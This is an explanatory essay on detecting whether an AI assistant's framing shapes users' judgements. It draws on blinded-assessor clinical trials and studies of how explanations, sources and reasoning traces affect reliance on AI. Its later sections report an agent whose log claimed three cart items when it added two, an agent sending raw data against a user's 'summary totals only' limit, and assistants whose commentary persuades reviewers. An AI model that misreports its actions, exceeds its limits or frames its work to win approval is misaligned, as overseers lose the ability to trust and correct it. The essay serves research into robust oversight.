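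The team then showed the negative description to 90 people online. Those who had to pass a comprehension test first no longer expected the AI to give them more correct answers, but they still expected it to make them faster. So an evaluator can't assume that a message changed people's expectations just because they saw it.

### Stated expectation against measured performance

Suppose the gauge showing "50%" had been wrong, and the scheduling assistant was really right 90% of the time. People who saw the gauge would presumably still have expected about 68% accuracy, and the others 79%. An evaluator who compared the two groups would find the same 11-point shift, even though the gauge was now misleading people.

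| Assistant's true accuracy | Error without the gauge | Error with the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 points too high | 18 points too high |
| 90% | 11 points too low | 22 points too low |

The comparison shows that expectations moved, but the evaluator needs a second measurement to tell whether they moved towards the truth. The evaluator can ask exposed users and held-out raters for a forecast that can be checked later, such as how many of the next 20 emails the assistant will classify correctly. It is best to ask each person only once, since a first answer can influence a second. People who don't know the framing then decide which emails contain a request. Kocielnik and colleagues had two people label the emails independently and kept only the emails where both labels agreed. The evaluator then counts the assistant's correct classifications, measures how far each forecast was from that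 count, and compares the average absolute error in the two groups. Using absolute errors prevents overestimates and underestimates from cancelling.

The forecast and the measurement have to refer to the same quantity, because the choice of quantity can change which group's beliefs appear more accurate. After the main task, users rated how often the assistant correctly detects meetings. Users of the high-recall version said 71%, which was 21 points above its accuracy but equal to the share of real requests it had detected. The exact match may be luck, but these users were right on a literal reading of the question. Users of the high-precision version said 58%, which was 8 points too high for accuracy and 20 points too high for the share of requests detected.

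People can also overestimate how much an assistant helps them while underestimating how well they perform overall. Kloft and colleagues asked people how many of 200 letters they would get right with and without an AI that did not actually exist, and asked again afterwards how many they thought they had got right. The estimates averaged 142 with the AI and 130 without it, while measured accuracy was equivalent to about 180 and 179. People badly underestimated their own performance, but they also expected about 13 extra correct answers from the AI, when the actual difference was between one and two. An evaluator who looked only at the forecasts with the AI switched on would have seen the underestimated performance and missed the overestimated benefit.

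Even that small difference is a complication, because it suggests that expecting help may slightly improve performance. Participants also responded 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found no such effect when they told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7, while a combined score for pointing speed and accuracy stayed between 5.5 and 5.6 bits per second. But with only 28 people, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one with the letters. When people do part of the work, measuring performance separately in each group is therefore safer than assuming that one figure holds for both.

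Surprise can serve as the measure of error as well. If a user expects each classification to be correct with probability c, and the assistant is actually correct with probability p, the average surprise per email is

−p log₂ c − (1 − p) log₂(1 − c).

For any given p, average surprise is lowest when c equals p, meaning the user expects the true figure. When p is 50%, average surprise is 1.30 bits for a user who expects 79% and 1.10 bits for one who expects 68%, compared with a minimum of 1 bit. When p is 90%, the same change in expectation, from 79% to 68%, raises average surprise from 0.53 bits to 0.67. The measure therefore behaves as a developer would want, since a true gauge lowers surprise and a false one raises it.

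It behaves that way because the user predicts whether the assistant will be right, which outsiders then judge. Under the surprise-avoidance criterion, the user predicts what the assistant will do, which the assistant itself decides. A false remark about what experienced travellers pay for can therefore help the user predict a hotel booking more accurately. As with the rescuer's lie about the blocked door, the evaluator would have to ask about the remark itself, and could check the answers against a hotel's booking records.

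## Blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients

Medical researchers have compared exposed and held-out raters for decades. Many clinical trials guard against observer bias by using blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment a patient received, so their hopes for it can't influence their verdicts. In a few trials, both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. If their verdicts differ consistently, the likely reason is that the unblinded assessors knew the treatment.

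The unblinded assessor corresponds to the exposed user, and the blinded assessor to the held-out rater. But nobody chose what the unblinded assessor knows in order to persuade them, so these trials show how far expectations can shift a judgement without deliberate persuasion.

In an often-cited example, neurologists examined people with multiple sclerosis after plasma exchange, a treatment that replaces the liquid part of the blood. The treatment appeared to work only in the assessments of neurologists who knew who had received it. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, warned that this result might be atypical, because it varied over time and appeared for only one of the trial's two experimental treatments. They searched for every trial of the same design.

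### The ratio of odds ratios

Suppose 100 patients with leg ulcers get a new dressing and 100 get the usual one. An ulcer that hasn't healed by the end counts as a failure. Both kinds of assessor judge all 200 patients, with these invented results:

| Assessors | Failures, new dressing | Failures, usual dressing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.43 |

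The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. For the blinded assessors, they are 40/60 with the new dressing and 50/50 with the usual one. Dividing the odds with the new dressing by the odds with the usual one gives the odds ratio, here 0.67. Below 1, it means that the new dressing helps. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) then compares the two kinds of assessor:

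ROR = OR(unblinded) / OR(blinded) = 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64.

An ROR below 1 means that the unblinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment. Researchers describe an ROR of 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio, which doesn't mean that 36% of patients were assessed wrongly. In this example, the unblinded assessors reported 10 fewer failures out of 200 patients.

### Results from trials with both kinds of assessor

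Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes needed judgement, such as angina severity or wound healing. In a trial of honey dressings, for instance, nurses who knew the treatment inspected leg ulcers in person, and a reviewer who didn't know it judged photographs of them.

The pooled ratio was 0.64, the same as in the invented example. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.43 to 0.96, nearly reaches 1, and the ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In the 12 trials where the researchers could compare the two verdicts patient by patient, the ratio was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), which is a smaller bias, estimated more precisely. When measured as a ratio of risks instead of odds, the exaggeration across all 21 trials was 22%.

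Rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness, show a similar bias. Across 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors added another 0.23. Dividing 0.23 by 0.34 gives an exaggeration of 68%, but both figures are uncertain, so the interval runs from 14% to 230%. The percentage also depends on how well the treatment works. An extra 0.23 would exaggerate a benefit of 0.8 by 29% and a benefit of 0.2 by 115%. Evaluators of an AI assistant would do better to report the shift in bits or rating points than as a share of the assistant's improvement.

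By 2024, researchers had found 66 trials with 9,451 patients, including some that assigned patients to either blinded or unblinded assessment. The 43 trials in the main analysis had a pooled ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 29%. The bias was larger in trials of treatments other than drugs (0.62) and in trials with industry funding (0.57).

Unblinded assessors don't always favour the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* finds that they exaggerate its effect by 27% on average when the outcome is the time until some event, but also finds a comparable bias towards the control treatment in special situations. The 2012 review contains a probable case, a trial that compared a new pill for an eye infection with the same drug given intravenously, perhaps because the doctors trusted the intravenous version more. An assistant's message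 could likewise discourage some users from the action it promotes, and an average over all users would hide this.

Because the bias varies so much, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct a trial that had only unblinded assessors. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) goes further, stating that no statistical technique can reliably remove such a bias afterwards. An evaluator who has data only from exposed users therefore can't get a trustworthy result by subtracting a typical expectation effect.

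### How assessors can mostly agree and still be biased

Differing verdicts on a few patients can bias a trial even when blinded and unblinded assessors agree on most of them. In the 12 trials with patient-by-patient data, the assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias. In the multiple sclerosis trial, changing it for two of the 140 patients would have been enough.

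The dressing example shows how this happens. In the real trials, assessors disagreed about a median of 28% of treated patients and 16% of controls, so suppose the same happens here:

| Verdicts | New dressing | Usual dressing |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded "failure", unblinded "healed" | 19 | 8 |
| Blinded "healed", unblinded "failure" | 9 | 8 |
| Same verdict | 72 | 84 |

The assessors agree on 156 of 200 patients (78%). Most of their disagreements cancel out, leaving a net change of ten patients in the new-dressing group. This doubles the apparent benefit, because the blinded assessors found a difference of only ten failures between the groups (40 versus 50).

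Agreement measures how often two verdicts match, while bias depends on whether the mismatches lean in one direction. Choosing a more reliable scale doesn't remove bias, because two assessors who hope for the same result can agree very well. Among the trials that used rating scales, the one with the largest bias used a scale with a reported reliability of 0.87 out of 1.

This makes bias hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose an exposed user and a held-out rater each judge whether actions are acceptable, they disagree about 22% of the actions, and the assistant's framing moves a net 3% of the user's verdicts from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". In a test of 50 actions, the framing would add 1.5 "acceptable" verdicts on average, while chance alone would typically change the difference between the user's and rater's counts by about 3. An evaluator would need about 1,900 actions for an 80%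 chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 165 if the net shift were 10%.

For this reason, Hróbjartsson and colleagues object to trials that validate unblinded verdicts by blindly assessing a subsample of patients, a check they call "inherently underpowered". A developer would make the same mistake by having held-out raters look at a few dozen actions and then reporting good agreement with users. Using several raters per action would average out some of the chance disagreement, and asking for credences instead of yes-or-no verdicts would let raters register smaller shifts.

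### Generous assessors

Unblinded assessors in the 2012 review counted 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. Because a treatment's effect is measured by comparing the two groups, the leniency towards controls offsets part of the leniency towards treated patients.

Daniele, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Main factors associated with variability in the assessment of the objective response*, studied a case from a breast cancer trial in which doctors knew who was receiving an additional drug, pertuzumab. These local doctors reported that tumours had shrunk enough to count as a response in 44.7% of patients with the drug and 37.2% without it. Blinded reviewers of the scans reported 40.5% and 32.9%. The local doctors were about four percentage points more generous to both groups, so the odds ratios were almost the same, 1.36 and 1.39.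 (They are above 1 because they count responses instead of failures.)

The local doctors' generosity didn't cancel out when Daniele and colleagues counted only patients with measurable tumours. The doctors' figures then give an odds ratio of 1.66, compared with 1.26 from the blinded reviewers' figures. This may be partly because the two groups disagreed about which patients qualified, as the doctors counted 364 and the reviewers 371. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of cases before anyone starts rating.

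An AI evaluation without a comparison action can't separate support for what the assistant did from a tendency to rate everything more generously. Suppose a friendly message raises users' approval of the non-refundable booking by one point on a seven-point scale. The message may have persuaded them that non-refundable rooms are sensible, or it may have put them in a better mood. If the evaluator also asks both groups about an action the message didn't mention, such as booking a taxi, and approval of that rises by a point too, mood is the better explanation. Credences are less prone to this problem because they can't all rise together if they have to add up to one.

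### Comparing different trials instead

Trials with both kinds of assessor are rare, and most researchers who study blinding compare blinded trials with unblinded ones. The largest such study, MetaBLIND, is *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It covered 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials on the same medical question, with 1,153 trials in total. The researchers compared the results of blinded and unblinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. As before, a ratio below 1 would mean that unblinded trials gave more favourable results.

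| People who were blinded or not | Source of the outcome | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Assessors' subjective judgements | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded assessors | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmissions | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare providers | Blinded assessors or patients | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |

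None of these estimates is clearly different from 1. The ratio for assessors, based on 397 of the trials, also didn't fall as outcomes became more subjective. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, though with wide intervals. The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, a team that included Hróbjartsson. They describe blinding as an established principle since around 1950.

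Comparing different trials can hide a real bias, because blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. Suppose researchers in a blinded trial monitor patients closely, make sure they use the treatment, and find an odds ratio of 0.60. An unblinded trial of the same treatment accepts any patient, and many use the treatment carelessly, so the true odds ratio there is 0.80. If its assessors exaggerate the effect by 25%, they will report 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The ratio of the two trials' odds ratios is then 1, so the comparison shows no bias.

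Moustgaard and colleagues consider this kind of confounding possible, although they expect other flaws in unblinded trials to make the bias look larger. They also mention that some blinded assessors may have learned which treatment patients received, and that the researchers may have misclassified some trials. Both problems would push the ratio towards 1. The choice of trials might do the same, since reviewers may be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results look alike. Where doctors consider blinding vital, every trial may use it, leaving no unblinded trials for comparison.

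Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients avoids most of these problems, but the trials that allow this comparison may be unusual. Before MetaBLIND, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) compared the two designs in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* and found the same split, with a ratio of 1.01 between trials and 0.64 within them. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), found signs of exaggerated effects with both designs, but rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate within trials and low between them. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) also concluded that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes.

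The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because a ratio of about 0.9 lies inside both MetaBLIND's interval for assessors and the interval from the 43 more recent trials. The average bias across medicine could be modest, with much larger biases in some trials. The within-trial design is the better model for detecting expectation-shaping, because the evaluator wants to know how framing changed judgements of a particular action. Comparing satisfaction between users of a talkative assistant and users of a quiet one would be closer to MetaBLIND, and could miss the effect if the two assistants also attract different users or handle different tasks.

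Within-trial comparisons can also show little or no difference between blinded and unblinded assessors. *Systematic bias between blinded independent central review and local assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) covers 76 cancer trials with 45,688 patients, in which both local investigators and blinded central reviewers assessed tumours. The ratio between the two groups' estimates of the treatment effect was 1.02 (0.97 to 1.07) for response rates and 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) for survival without the disease getting worse. Half of the trials were double-blind, so their local investigators weren't supposed to know the treatment either, but the trials where investigators did know it showed no clear bias.

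Standard rules for measuring tumours may have left less room for hope to influence the assessments. Even so, 17 of the 76 trials had an outcome that was statistically significant according to only one set of assessors. In nine of those 17, only the blinded reviewers found a significant effect, which suggests chance disagreement more than optimism among local doctors. Chance could also explain why a single assistant passes with users and fails with held-out raters.

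### Photographs instead of patients

In 16 of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, the blinded and unblinded assessors also used different procedures. Many of the blinded assessors saw photographs, while the unblinded ones saw the patient. Someone at the bedside can press a wound or look at it from another angle, so the assessors may disagree because one could examine the patient more closely.

Errors by the blinded assessors can look exactly like observer bias. Suppose the treatment truly fails in 30 of 100 patients with the new dressing and 50 of 100 with the usual one, and the unblinded nurses get every patient right. The blinded assessors misread 15% of the photographs, whether or not the ulcer has healed. They will report about 36 failures with the new dressing and 50 with the usual one, for an odds ratio of 0.56 instead of 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.76, although nobody was biased.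 *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (2017) treats such equal error rates in both groups of patients as typical of blinded assessors. These errors favour neither treatment, but they make a real difference look smaller.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked whether this and other differences between assessors could explain their result:

| Feature of the trial | Ratio when present | Ratio when absent |
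|---|---|---|
| Same procedure for both kinds of assessor | 0.72 (0.27 to 1.92) | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.95) |
| Same profession | 0.50 (0.22 to 1.10) | 0.72 (0.48 to 1.07) |
| Blinding probably effective | 0.81 (0.50 to 1.33) | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Trials with the same procedure still suggest a bias, but there are only five of them and the interval is too wide to be conclusive. Each of the 21 trials had at least one confounder on the researchers' list. For most trials, two team members judged whether these confounders were present from reports with the relevant results blanked out, so that the results couldn't influence them. Anyone who judges whether a briefing for held-out raters is neutral should likewise do so before seeing the raters' responses.

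Trial designers can match what blinded and unblinded assessors see by having blinded assessors examine patients in person, or by adding an unblinded assessor who sees only the photographs. The second solution also works well for AI assistants. A user who watched the assistant search for hotels has seen prices and room descriptions that don't appear in a one-line log of the booking. The evaluator can show held-out raters a recording of the user's screen with the assistant's commentary removed, and show another group from the same pool the recording with the commentary. Any systematic difference between these groups comes from the commentary. If the user's verdict differs from the verdict of the group who saw the commentary, the cause is something else, such as having to pay for the room.

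### Assessors who find out

Blinded assessors sometimes work out who received which treatment. In a pilot trial of support for caregivers of stroke survivors, LeLaurin and colleagues asked the assessors to guess each participant's group. The guesses were significantly associated with the true groups, according to the review *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, perhaps because participants had accidentally given clues.

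Leakage makes framing look weaker than it is. Suppose the true framing share is 1 bit, and a quarter of the held-out raters learn what the assistant said and respond as exposed users do. Those raters don't differ from the users, so the evaluator measures only 0.75 bits. If all the raters learn it, the evaluator measures 0 bits, even though the framing still affects the users.

On this reasoning, trials with leaky blinding should have ratios closer to 1. In the table above, they have the lowest ratio, 0.40. That is weak evidence against the reasoning, because it comes from only six trials, which may have had more biased unblinded assessors or other problems.

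The obvious precautions are to tell patients not to mention their treatment and to hide visible clues. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite orthopaedic researchers who digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons couldn't identify the implant. The alterations didn't make the surgeons' quality ratings less reliable. Researchers should also report what they did. Of 52 trials in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, 18 relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. The researchers in all 18 said that the assessors were blinded, but in five they didn't say how they kept them blinded.

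An assistant's framing can reach held-out raters through the record of its actions. A booking confirmation might include the note "non-refundable rate, as experienced travellers prefer", and a coding assistant may defend a risky change in the comments it adds to the code. Evaluators need to remove such remarks from what raters see while still showing everything the assistant did. If the assistant emailed the remark to the hotel, deleting the email would hide part of what it did, so the evaluator can describe the email in neutral words instead.

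Evaluators can then test for leakage by asking raters, after they have given their verdicts, what they think the assistant told the user. Raters may guess correctly without a leak, because a rater who sees a non-refundable booking may guess that the assistant recommended one, just as a doctor may guess that a patient who recovered had the better drug. Specific details are better evidence of a leak, for example if a rater mentions seasoned travellers who weren't in the material they were given.

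### Different kinds of assessors, and different cases

The blinded assessor in a trial may be a radiologist and the unblinded one a surgeon, who differ in training and perhaps in attachment to the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expected assessors who were more involved in a trial to show more bias, but found no significant association (P = 0.60). With 21 trials, they could easily have missed a real association.

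Trial designers can use assessors of the same profession with similar experience, and have each judge some patients blinded and others unblinded. In an AI evaluation, randomly assigning raters from one pool deals with differences between people, but those raters still aren't the people whose money or files are at stake. To learn how real users respond, the evaluator has to randomly vary the assistant's message among real users and record their credences before the assistant acts.

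Blinded assessors may also see only the cases someone chose to send them. In many large trials, a central committee reviews outcomes reported by doctors at each hospital. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, found that treatment effects were the same on average whether committees or hospital doctors assessed the outcomes (ratio 1.00, 0.97 to 1.04, across 47 trials). But the result depended on whether the hospital doctors were blinded and on how cases reached the committee.

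Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where a committee reviewed unblinded doctors' verdicts, because committees often know the earlier verdict or review only the events that doctors reported. If a hopeful doctor overlooks a mild heart attack, a committee that receives only reported heart attacks can't correct the mistake.

A company that sends users' complaints about its assistant to independent reviewers has the same problem. Users whose expectations the assistant has changed don't complain, so the reviewers never see the cases where expectation-shaping worked best. Held-out raters need a random sample of all the assistant's actions, without the users' verdicts.

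## The same AI answer shown with and without its explanation

When blinded and unblinded doctors disagree about a patient, researchers often can't check who is right. Experiments on AI explanations can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. People judge the same AI answer either with or without its explanation, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

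### Accepting more and judging better

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in earlier experiments of this kind. Those experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people classified deceptive reviews correctly 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was correct 87% of the time. With an AI that accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing.

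Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Participants with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases supporting the recommendation. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without the explanation and 88% with it. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice improved accuracy on its mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

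An evaluator should therefore measure the effect on right and wrong answers separately. Suppose raters judge an assistant's actions, half of them good and half bad, and accept these invented percentages:

| Actions | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Bad | 40% | 25% | 55% |

Both explanations raise acceptance of good actions by 15 points. Explanation A also lowers acceptance of bad actions by 15 points, so it helps raters tell good actions from bad ones. Explanation B raises acceptance of bad actions by the same amount, so it makes raters accept more without judging better. A developer who tested only good actions couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

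Overall accuracy can be misleading too. If 90% of the actions were good, explanation B would raise the share of correct decisions from 60% to 72%, even though it makes raters no better at recognising bad actions.

*Signal detection theory* makes the same distinction more formally, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI advice. Let H be the share of good actions that people accept and F the share of bad ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Then

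d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well raters tell good answers from bad ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before they accept an answer. Without an explanation, d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. Explanation A raises d′ to 1.35 and leaves c at 0. Explanation B barely changes d′ (0.55) but lowers c to −0.40, so raters accept answers on weaker evidence. These measures are most useful when the acceptance rate is close to 0% or 100%, where it can't fall or rise much further.

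### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions came from 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

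For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. The answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the researchers deleted them to make the versions without one. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real and mostly accurate.

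| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance whether or not the answer is right. The larger rise for right answers might mean explanations also informed people a little, but the researchers don't report the difference between the two rises as significant. Participants didn't find the explanations for right answers more convincing. When there were no sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations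 also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

With sources, acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points and acceptance of wrong ones fell by 10, the same pattern as explanation A. That is a good result given that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who check sources may be more careful anyway. Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

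When answers came without an explanation or sources, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some people read closely enough to notice the contradictions, and that a more polished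 explanation of the same wrong answer would have fooled them.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether showing this trace helps people judge the answer. The study divided 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

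| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided version really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the gap between the two was 21 points, the same as with the two-sided version. The summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and it increased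 acceptance of right ones by more.

Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which makes it a promising format, but a larger study could change the ranking.

In some experiments, explanations clearly inform people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of correct predictions and recovered from 27.5% of incorrect ones. With an explanation written by a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by experts helped less (68.3% and 36.2%). An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check the explanation against the text. That can't fully explain the improvement, because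 Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Even if one explanation informs people, evaluators can't assume that another will do so on the same kind of task.

### Approving an agent's work

People who approve an agent's actions have a harder job, because the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of a web-browsing agent. One participant was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The agent added only two items to the cart but recorded three in its log, and the participant believed the log.

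The team then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were. Across the team's studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable".

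Other small studies find the same mismatch between trust and accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in the way that would have exposed the defect. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found signs that people trust a plan more after the model has refined it, without getting better at judging whether the plan is correct. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some participants overlooked that an agent's chosen itinerary conflicted with the task's requirements.

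Companies can't detect this problem from their approval logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions looks the same whether the reviewer thought carefully or approved everything. A company could detect it by mixing simulated actions it knows are bad into the review queue, randomly choosing which reviewers see the agent's explanation, and computing both effects.

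### Raters who lack the facts

The main objection to held-out raters is that they may reject a good action because they don't know why it was good. Suppose the assistant books a non-refundable room after correctly telling the user that the refundable ones have sold out. The user accepts the booking, a rater who knows nothing about availability rejects it, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the assistant manipulated the user.

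Some of the right answers that people rejected in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may be cases of this. But 28 participants gave another reason, writing that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". These participants took a missing explanation as a warning sign, so the bare answer wasn't a neutral baseline. They had seen other answers with explanations, which made the omission easy to notice. Evaluators can reduce this problem by showing each rater only one format.

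Missing facts can also make raters too lenient. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. In their main example, the user lets the agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which seems fine unless you know that the agent copied raw invoice rows into it several steps earlier.

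| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Reviewers with the fewest facts, who saw only a short description of each action, approved almost all of the legitimate actions and more than half of the unsafe ones. If held-out raters saw only that description, they would often approve what the user approved, and a developer might take their agreement as proof that the assistant had done nothing wrong.

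The usual reply to the objection that held-out raters are missing facts is to give them a neutral briefing, and these figures mostly support it. Approval of unsafe actions fell by 22.5 points when the details, instructions and log were added, while approval of legitimate actions fell by only 4.2. The sources in the experiment with Theta also acted as a kind of briefing, and they helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, a briefing that supplies facts can also influence people in other ways.

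### Who writes the briefing

A neutral tone is not enough to prevent expectation-shaping. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Some also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

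People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The explanations drew on the same facts that everyone could see in the table, so they can't have worked by giving people new facts. The "neutral" version still gave reasons for the AI's prediction, and people followed it at least as often as the extremely persuasive one.

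An evaluator who asks a language model to write a calm summary of an assistant's reasons may add a framing instead of removing one. Copying the relevant passages from the original documents is safer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it by a search program, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. The explanation was also quick to use, but it led people to rely on the AI too much and made them less accurate.

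When the briefing covers an agent's own actions, it can come from a program that records those actions. Hossain and colleagues designed a recorder that logs the agent's commands and their effects, and never uses the agent's description of what it did. Their best-performing interface shows the user's exact instructions and what the pending action would do, but not whether the action breaks those instructions.

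This design still has two weaknesses. First, the order and emphasis of the facts may influence reviewers, who approved 32.5% of unsafe actions when they read a chronological log and 24.2% when they read the same facts organised around the consequence. After adjustment, approval was 7.9 points lower with the second format, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the difference may be due to chance. Second, the recorder can miss violations. In a separate test of the software, it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when its records were incomplete. If a briefing omits such a violation, users and held-out raters will probably both approve the action, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. Hossain and colleagues warn that the summary becomes "a new point of trust" and propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong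 summaries.

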